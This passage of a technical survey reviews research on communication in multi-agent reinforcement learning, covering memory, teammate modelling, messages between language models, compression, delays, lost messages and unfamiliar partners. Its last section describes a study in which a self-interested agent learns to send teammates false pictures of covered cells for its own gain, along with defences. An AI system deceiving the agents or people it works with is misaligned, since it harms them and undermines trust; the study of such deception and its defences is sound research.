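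A gain from memory also doesn't prove that agents were inferring hidden facts. Memory helped on all nine of the original SMAX maps, although scripted teams did well on most of the StarCraft maps on which those nine are modelled. A recurrent network can count steps, unlike a memoryless one, so part of the gain may come from keeping track of time.

The results in the other three columns are less reliable. A task passed if the value for any agent, under any training set-up, exceeded the average for the shuffled data, which is an easy test to pass. PIF has a more serious problem, because exact calculation would give zero for every decentralised team. An agent's action depends only on its own history, its current observation and chance, and the formula already accounts for the first two. Any positive estimate must therefore come from limited samples and incomplete histories. It may still reflect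 something useful, since the share of Overcooked layouts that passed rose from 20 to 82 per cent when the designers hid information. DAI avoids this problem by leaving out agent j's current observation, through which agent i's last move can affect j. But i's past can also predict j's action because both agents are about to react to the same event.

The particle tasks show why low PIF and DAI scores don't mean that messages are useless. Two of the three tasks have messages built in. In Speaker-Listener, memory raised the return by 14.8, and directed influence was higher than in the other two tasks. In Simple Reference, each agent knows the other's goal and can send it a rich message at every step, yet both PIF and DAI were low. Once a message arrives, it is part of the receiver's own observation, so the sender's information adds little to what the receiver already has.

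Tessera and colleagues did not add a message channel to any task. Their audit shows what two common learners could achieve on the tasks as provided, but it can't show that a channel would not have helped. For example, the original coin game lasts one step and so needs no memory, but a message in it is worth 5.

### Modelling a teammate instead of hearing from it

An agent can sometimes work out for itself what a message would have told it. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, present AIM, a method that replaces messages with a model of each teammate. It builds the model in three parts:

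- **Perception.** The agent takes the things it can see that the teammate can also see, and recalculates their positions from the teammate's point of view.
- **Belief.** From its own history, the agent computes a vector meant to capture what lies behind the teammate's decisions.
- **Action.** A network uses both to predict the teammate's action. Training compares the prediction with what the teammate really did.

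The agent then selects the k teammates whose views it can reconstruct best, combines their belief vectors using attention, and feeds the result into its Q-network. QMIX trains the team. Unlike MAIC's, AIM's teammate model has a loss that directly rewards correct predictions.

Over five seeds, AIM outperformed the message-based methods MAIC and T2MAC on hard StarCraft maps such as corridor and 6h_vs_8z. On SMACv2, it matched or beat both. The table compares AIM with QMIX on four of the original maps.

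| Map | QMIX | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| 3M_vs_2z5m | 32.3% | 93.3% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.0% | 67.6% |

Wu and colleagues take AIM's lead over the message-based methods as evidence that communication has a negligible effect when agents are near one another. This is consistent with the overlap in what StarCraft units see, but the experiment compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of communication. Adding messages to AIM would test the claim directly.

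AIM won 67.6 per cent of battles, while QMIX won none. AIM computes everything from the agent's own observations, so its agents have no more information at run time than QMIX's do, and the gain must come from better training or a better network. QMIX's score is also a reason for caution about baselines, because MAPPO agents that did not communicate won 88.4 per cent of battles on the same map in the figures that Shaik and colleagues collected, though perhaps with more training.

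Modelling can't replace every message. In the coin game, for example, the receiver can't work out how the coin landed by modelling the sender. In Wu and colleagues' tests, removing any part of the model lowered performance, and so did including too many teammates.

### Sharing observations or sharing what was learned

Agents can also exchange the results of their learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) used a small hunting task to separate this from the exchange of information. Two hunters with a limited view had up to 100 steps to catch a randomly moving prey, and both had to be close to it. Each hunter had its own reward, mainly 300 for a catch, and trained its own policy with PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to teams.

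Over ten seeds, the researchers compared hunters that shared nothing, only their observations, only their policy parameters, or both. A hunter that received parameters averaged them with its own.

Sharing observations raised the median reward. With a well-trained policy, both hunters could then close in on the prey once either had found it. Sharing parameters also raised the median and made results more consistent from run to run, because an improvement one hunter discovered spread to the other.

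These benefits are different, because another hunter's parameters can't show where the prey is once training is over. An experiment that compared only the first and last arrangements couldn't separate the benefit of knowing more from the benefit of learning faster. The same problem can arise with many message-based methods, because their agents share one network, so the agents in the baselines without messages should share one too.

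The researchers fixed in advance what the hunters sent and when, so the hunters didn't learn either one. But the researchers' software makes it easy to switch communication on and off without changing anything else. Maisonhaute and colleagues examined five widely used toolkits and found none that treats communication as a separate module. That may be one reason controlled comparisons are rare.

### Messages between language models

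The same questions arise when the agents are large language models. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, studied pairs in which a sender sees the broad context of a task and a receiver with a narrow view takes the next step. They prompted existing models to follow a fixed protocol, so no reward shaped the content of the messages, as it does when reinforcement-learning agents learn to communicate. Because the receiver had never adapted to a channel, removing its messages is the same as never having provided them, so the ablation directly measures the gain from communication.

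The main tests used a receiver with 9 billion parameters and messages of up to 128 tokens. The score was the share of steps on which the receiver chose both the right target, such as a file or tool, and the right kind of action.

| Benchmark | No message | Full context | Message from an 80-billion-parameter model | Message from an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
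| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

Messages from the larger model helped on ContextBench, made no difference on τ-bench and hurt performance on the other two. They also raised the score on RepoBench, another coding benchmark, from 64.2 to 83.3 per cent. The τ-bench and ToolSandbox figures come from only 72 steps each, but the ContextBench gain held up at 17 percentage points in a larger sample of 2,390 steps.

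Xie and colleagues describe the value of a message as a gain minus a "protocol tax". The gain is how much the message would improve the best possible receiver of the same kind. The tax is how much the message widens the gap between the real receiver and that ideal one. On ToolSandbox and BFCL, the receiver could do nearly everything unaided, so a message could improve its performance only slightly but could reduce it a lot. On ContextBench, it lacked useful context, but the whole context was more than it could handle, much as shared observations were for the StarCraft teams.

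The last column serves the same purpose as matching network sizes. On ContextBench, messages lowered the score when the sender was no more capable than the receiver, even though the sender still saw the broader context. The gain in the previous column therefore depended on the larger model's skill in picking out what mattered. Stronger models could help each other even when they were equally capable. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played both roles, messages raised its ContextBench score from 60.0 to 85.3 per cent.

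Xie and colleagues also gave identical ContextBench messages to eight different receivers, which removes differences between senders. Six of them chose the right target and action on 69 to 73 per cent of steps. MiniMax-M2.5 picked the right target on 61 per cent of steps, but chose the right action on only 5 per cent of those steps. Receivers often named the correct file but chose to read it when the task called for an edit.

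## Limited channels and unfamiliar or self-interested partners

Most of the teams described so far exchanged lists of precise numbers over a channel that delivered every message instantly and intact. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume such a channel. Real radio links have limited capacity, delay some messages and drop others. Most agents had also trained alongside their teammates for a shared reward, whereas a new partner may have different habits or its own goals. The last two premises are that messages arrive with acceptable overhead and that the gain persists with real channels and new partners. Both depend on how teams cope with these conditions.

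### Learning how precise a message should be

A learned message is usually a list of 32-bit numbers, so a message of 64 numbers takes 2,048 bits. A gate can block the message but can't shorten it. Rounding the numbers saves bits but, as with DIAL's one-bit messages, prevents gradients from passing back through the message.

Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, extend a method called DDCL, which solves this problem with random noise that the sender and receiver share. In essence, it works as follows:

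1. The sender's network outputs a number z.
2. Synchronised generators give both agents the same random number ε, between −δ/2 and δ/2, where δ is the spacing of a grid.
3. The sender rounds (z + ε)/δ to a whole number m and transmits m.
4. The receiver computes ẑ = δm − ε.

With δ = 1, z = 2.3 and ε = 0.4, the sender adds ε to z and rounds 2.7 to 3, and the receiver subtracts ε to get 2.6. Over many draws of ε, the error is spread evenly between −δ/2 and δ/2, whatever z is. The receiver therefore gets z plus independent noise, and the gradient can pass back to the sender as if there had been no rounding.

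Training also adds a price for each number in a message:

log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

This upper bound on the expected number of bits is 0 for a value of 0 and 3 for a value of 3.5δ. Because the noise has a fixed size, a sender can make its messages easier to tell apart only by using larger numbers, which raise the bound.

In the first test, a speaker saw a goal on an 8 × 8 grid and a listener had to walk to it. The goal was in one of six cells, with probabilities ranging from 51.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The listener always succeeded. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 15.98 bits for the rarest, so it had learned to keep messages about common goals short.

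Kapoor and colleagues compare the 0.25 bits with a fixed six-bit code, which could name any of the 64 cells. But only six cells ever contain the goal, so three bits are enough. The learned protocol averages 4.75 bits, which is more than three and well above the theoretical minimum of 1.81. The researchers attribute the excess partly to the penalty being only an upper bound, and partly to too little training on rare goals, the rarest of which appeared in only 52 training episodes.

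A moderate price reduced traffic from about 110 to 90 bits per episode without causing any failures. At a much higher price, the speaker sent only a few bits and the success rate fell to 55 per cent. (One caption in the paper describes success as still perfect at that price.)

The researchers added DDCL to IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC, and tested them in Traffic Junction, Predator-Prey and football. DDCL cut message traffic by a factor of 10 to 100,000, usually without lowering the success rate. They report that IC3Net's success rate in one football task rose by 467 per cent. Since a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, the original IC3Net must have succeeded less than 18 per cent of the time. Niu and colleagues measured 70 per cent for IC3Net in a similar task, so much of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. The savings in bits are more convincing because they appear with every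 method. In the hard version of Traffic Junction, however, rounding TarMAC's messages to a fixed number of bits was also competitive. DDCL also requires the agents' random-number generators to stay synchronised, and Kapoor and colleagues have not tested what happens when they don't.

### Shorter messages without a smaller memory

In CommNet, an agent's message is the same vector it uses as its memory. Shortening the message to one number therefore leaves the agent with only one number for its own decisions. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In its method, SLIM, each agent encodes its observation as a vector that goes directly to its policy. A second network compresses this vector into a short message for teammates. The receiver combines incoming messages using attention and can keep old ones in a cache.

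To compare methods fairly, the researchers limit each agent to a budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the team that the agent sends to, k is the number of rounds per time step and d is the number of values in a message. Broadcasting 64 values once uses the same budget as sending 64 values to half the team in each of two rounds. The table gives results with a budget of 64, averaged over four training runs. CommFormer, a transformer-based method, failed to learn the navigation task.

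| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, medium (steps, fewer is better) | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation, 4 agents (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

With 20 agents in the navigation task, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC earned 0.02. Reducing the communication budget from 64 to 1 lowered SLIM's performance only slightly, but lowered that of most other methods much more.

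Separating messages from the policy can't fully explain this, because TarMAC also separates them and still deteriorated in every task except navigation. TarMAC's messages also arrive one step late, whereas SLIM's arrive before the agents act. Testing a version of SLIM that used one vector for both the message and the policy would isolate the effect of separating them. The experiment also has no team without messages, so it doesn't measure how much a one-value message helps. One value can carry far more than one bit, since a 32-bit number can distinguish about four billion situations. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't account for rounding, delays or lost messages.

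*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) tests another way to shorten messages. Its method, MARC, trains messages to help a network predict the agents' next observations. The sender uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite a message's ten numbers as a sum of waves, then transmits only some of the waves' coefficients. The receiver uses these to reconstruct an approximate message.

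Heavier compression lowered performance, but the agents still learned. On one StarCraft map, VDN with compressed messages did far better than VDN without messages. Pina and colleagues describe this as communication over a lossy channel, but the transform discards the same part of every message throughout training, so the agents can learn to put important information in the part that remains. Sending six coefficients is then much like sending a message of six numbers, and the researchers didn't compare the two. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when whole messages disappear at random.

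### Asking for one fact at a time

A receiver can also save bandwidth by requesting only the fact it needs. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, use this approach for tasks whose observations fall into groups. One of their tasks simulates a company's computer network with nine subnets of up to 16 computers each. Six learning agents play the attackers in a cyber-defence exercise, and each knows only about the computers it has reached. At each exchange:

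1. The receiver computes a query from what it has observed and what it is missing, and uses it to pick a subnet.
2. It picks the teammate that seems most useful to ask about that subnet.
3. The teammate uses the query to pick one computer in that subnet, and replies with its own observation of that computer.

Choosing in stages means scoring 30 options (9 + 5 + 16) instead of 720 combinations (9 × 5 × 16). An extra training loss encourages agents to ask for information that they lack and their teammate has.

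Zhao and colleagues compared HiComm with two other message-based methods, CACOM and T2MAC. They also measured a lower baseline, where agents send nothing, and an upper one, where every agent receives all its teammates' observations. They trained the teams with both MAPPO and IPPO. Traffic figures are per receiver per episode.

| Team | Reward, MAPPO | Traffic, MAPPO | Reward, IPPO | Traffic, IPPO |
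|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 990 | 0 KB | 1,436 | 0 KB |
| CACOM | 1,692 | 36.8 KB | 1,517 | 41.3 KB |
| T2MAC | 1,554 | 134.2 KB | 1,623 | 143.8 KB |
| HiComm | 1,941 | 7.7 KB | 1,527 | 8.4 KB |
| All observations shared | 2,110 | 8,420.6 KB | 1,763 | 8,420.6 KB |

With MAPPO, HiComm recovered 85 per cent of the difference between the floor and the ceiling, using less than a thousandth of the ceiling's traffic. With IPPO, it recovered only 28 per cent, while T2MAC recovered 57 per cent. HiComm recovered between 62 and 73 per cent on SMACv2 with both learning algorithms, and about 70 per cent in football.

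The MAPPO result looks better partly because the MAPPO team without messages scored so low. Without messages, agents have the same information at run time whether they trained with MAPPO or IPPO, yet the IPPO team earned 446 points more. HiComm with MAPPO gained 951 points over the silent MAPPO team but only 505 over the silent IPPO team. The traffic figures may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues' description of what they counted includes the reply but doesn't mention the query.

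Sharing every observation raised the reward on SMACv2 in these tests but severely reduced the win rates of Bae and colleagues' QMIX teams. The harm from surplus information therefore seems to depend on how the agents learn.

### When a message arrives too late

Suppose the sender in the coin game reports the coin correctly, but the message takes one step to arrive, and in the meantime someone turns the coin over with probability 0.2. A receiver that follows the message earns 8 on average, compared with 5 without a message and 10 with an up-to-date one. The delay therefore reduces the message's value from 5 to 3.

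Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost under Cross-Timestep Delays*, estimate both effects and combine them in a score for messages from agent j to agent i:

cᵢⱼ = [Qᵢ(late message) − Qᵢ(no message)] − λ KL(π̃ᵢ(timely message) ‖ π̃ᵢ(late message))

The first part is the communication gain of that message, expressed as a difference between Q-values. The second is the delay cost, where π̃ᵢ gives the action probabilities implied by the Q-values and λ weights the penalty. The timely message describes the sender's current situation and is available only during training.

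The researchers also prove an upper bound on the return lost through delay:

loss ≤ 2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ) × E Σₜ γᵗ √(Δₜ / 2)

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward per step, and Δₜ is the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities with the timely message and with the late one. If late messages never changed what an agent did, the bound would be zero. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.02 at every step, it is ten times the largest possible loss.

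Subtracting the delay cost is also hard to justify, because the gain already reflects the delay. In the coin example, the late message is worth using even though an earlier one would have been better. Yet on one StarCraft map, the method performed worse with no penalty (λ = 0) than with a moderate one, possibly because the estimated gains are noisy and the penalty filters out messages likely to mislead.

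In CDCMA, the method based on this score, each agent predicts the score for every teammate and requests messages only from those whose predicted score is positive. The sender includes a forecast of its next few observations so that the message is less out of date when it arrives. The receiver combines the messages, giving more weight to relevant ones and to those with high predicted scores.

Gao and colleagues tested CDCMA with random delays of one to five steps. Each table entry shows the four-run average with the easiest mix of delays, then with the hardest.

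| Task | CDCMA | TGCNet | T2MAC | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (reward) | −1.70, −1.89 | −2.08, −2.56 | −2.23, −2.53 | −3.11, −4.42 |
| Predator-Prey (reward) | −0.93, −0.97 | −1.53, −1.75 | −1.10, −1.66 | −1.82, −1.85 |
| Overseer and 2 Roaches (wins) | 87.5%, 63.3% | 63.3%, 49.2% | 37.5%, 20.3% | 58.6%, 24.2% |
| Overseer and 10 Banelings (wins) | 92.2%, 73.4% | 66.4%, 44.5% | 33.6%, 25.0% | 32.8%, 25.0% |

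CDCMA did best throughout, but its win rates fell by 19 to 24 percentage points as delays grew. In the navigation task, removing the forecasts reduced its performance more than removing any other part. In Predator-Prey, it did best when forecasting five steps ahead, which matched the longest delay, and forecasting further ahead made results worse.

The comparison doesn't include a team without messages, so it can't show whether a late message is better than none. The researchers had to reimplement CoDe, one of the two competing methods designed for delays, and they tested the other, DACOM, without the part that decides how long to wait for messages. CDCMA also assumes that requests arrive instantly and that every message eventually gets through.

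### Lost messages and false ones

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested six kinds of communication failure with four simulated agents on a 20 × 20 grid. The agents follow hand-written rules, so the results show how existing protocols fail but not whether learning agents would adapt. In the navigation task, a coordinator tells each agent which waypoint to visit next. Agents without this information wander at random.

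| Channel | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 96.7% |
| Messages half a second late | 65.8% |
| Agents up to 10 steps out of step with one another | 52.2% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| No capacity left | 3.6% |
| Stored information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| No communication | 3.6% |

This task shows how much a team can lose when its members depend entirely on messages. In a second task, each agent detected objects in its own part of the grid, and the team combined the detections. The team scored 95.8 with or without communication on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections, but the score fell to 14.0 when messages contained outdated or conflicting information.

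This happened because the agents counted an object as present if any agent reported it, so a missing message did no harm but every false report added an object that wasn't there. Bansal and Gangwani propose that agents stop using messages when the channel becomes unreliable, but they didn't test this. Messages couldn't raise the score in this task even on a perfect channel, so the experiment could show only their risks.

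To counter message loss, the researchers tested sending every message twice. If a channel loses 80 per cent of messages independently, it loses both copies 64 per cent of the time. In the navigation task, sending duplicates raised the share of waypoints reached from 10.0 to 21.9 per cent at 80 per cent loss, and from 55.0 to 86.1 per cent at 40 per cent loss. Duplicates helped less when losses came in bursts, because both copies tended to be lost together. With bursts, the share at 40 per cent loss rose only from 58.3 to 68.3 per cent.

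Sending two copies also doubles the traffic. When Bansal and Gangwani kept the total fixed by halving each message, agents reached only 34.2 per cent of waypoints on a perfect channel, because the shortened messages could identify only half the grid. They conclude that teams have to choose between complete messages and repeated ones, but this conflict comes from a wasteful code. Each message uses 400 32-bit numbers to identify one of 400 cells, when nine bits would be enough. A better code could fit more than a thousand copies into the same capacity.

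The agents could also make better use of the messages they receive. A waypoint usually stays the same for many steps, so an agent that remembered its last instruction should cope with many missing messages. TMC's receivers already reuse old messages and, according to Liu and colleagues, ignore any that are too old. Reusing messages protects against occasional losses, but it would make the detection task's problem worse if the stored information were out of date.

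### Habits that fail with a new partner

Even over a perfect channel, agents may not coordinate with partners they didn't train with. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues studied this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), using a game where four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions at every step. The agents share a reward for correct predictions, and each sees its two neighbours' actions from the previous step.

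The researchers trained agents with and without memory, as well as "blind" agents that received no observations. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed cycles, such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

| Agents | With the agents they trained with | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
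| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because a team can succeed by settling on a fixed pattern of actions. Even the agents that could see hardly used their observations. Their actions had low mutual information with both their observations and their memory. When the partners changed, the fixed pattern no longer worked, and sight gave the agents little or no advantage.

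To remedy this, Tessera and colleagues changed the training task. They trained new agents from scratch with two partners that cycled through their actions, starting each episode at a random point in their cycles. The agents could not predict these partners by fixed habit, so they had to watch them. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycles and predict the next actions. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents' actions now depended much more on what they had seen and remembered.

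The same kind of network can therefore learn either a fixed habit or a response to its partners' behavior, depending on the task. But the agents in the redesigned task had trained with these cycling partners, so the experiment doesn't show that they could adapt to a new kind of partner. The agents also had no message channel, but the result is relevant to learned communication because a protocol is a convention.

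### A partner that learns to mislead

A partner that does know the team's protocol can use it against the team. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Blumenkamp and Prorok studied agents that exchange messages with their neighbours through a graph neural network. In the coverage task, six agents explore a grid and earn a reward for each cell that no agent has visited. In a second version, only cells on one side of the grid earn a reward. In the path-planning task, 16 agents must reach their own goals without occupying the same cell.

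The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers trained a cooperative team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards.
2. They froze the team's policies and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward.
3. They let the team resume training with the self-interested agent present.

In the second stage, the self-interested agent followed this gradient:

g = E Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ

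Here z stands for all the agents' observations, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the self-interested agent's own parameters, and Aₙ measures how much better than expected the outcome was for that agent. The sum includes every agent's action aⱼ because the self-interested agent's messages influence what its teammates do. Training therefore strengthens messages that lead others to act in its favour, although the objective does not reward it for lying or for harming the team.

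The table gives average returns per agent. The numbers in brackets are the self-interested agent's own returns.

| Situation | Coverage | Coverage of one side | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Self-interested agent sends messages | 45.6 (103.7) | 34.8 (90.9) | 8.9 (37.7) |
| Self-interested agent can't send messages | 58.6 (45.5) | 47.5 (27.6) | 28.0 (17.8) |
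| Team retrained with the agent present | 60.8 (32.9) | 50.8 (10.4) | 27.1 (5.6) |

The self-interested agent more than doubled its own return in every task when it could send messages. Its teammates did worse than a cooperative team that had never communicated. Without messages, the agent earned far less and did the team much less harm, so its messages caused most of the damage.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. In the coverage task, the network's accuracy score was 0.82 for cooperative agents and 0.29 for the self-interested one. Further analysis showed that the self-interested agent's messages gave its teammates a false picture of which cells the team had already covered. The low score alone did not establish this, because the agent could have been using a new code, but its teammates still interpreted messages in the old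 way.

The self-interested agent learned to mislead others only when the agents had something to compete for. When the environment physically separated them, so that they didn't compete for the same cells, its messages didn't affect performance.

After retraining, the team regained most of what it had lost, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had without sending any messages. In the one-sided coverage and path-planning tasks, the retrained team also did better than the team without messages, so its members could still benefit from communicating with one another. In ordinary coverage, its return of 60.8 was slightly below the 63.2 of the team without messages, but the difference is within the variation between test episodes.

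This remedy requires the team to train with the agent that is misleading it. The researchers didn't test the retrained team against a new self-interested agent, and they left for future work the case where both sides keep learning.

Other methods try to judge each message as it arrives. Liu and colleagues describe one that uses a statistical model to give each message a confidence weight. It assumes that the team knows how many agents are uncooperative, but not which ones. In another, ADMAC, a receiver computes its preferences over actions as

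v = f(h) + Σⱼ wⱼ g(o, mⱼ)

where h is its memory, o is its observation and mⱼ is the message from agent j. A learned estimator sets the weight wⱼ between 0 and 1 according to how reliable the message seems, so a suspicious message has little effect on the action. This can work if a false message conflicts with what the receiver sees or remembers. In the coin game, however, the receiver can't see the coin, so a false report of "heads" looks exactly like a true one.
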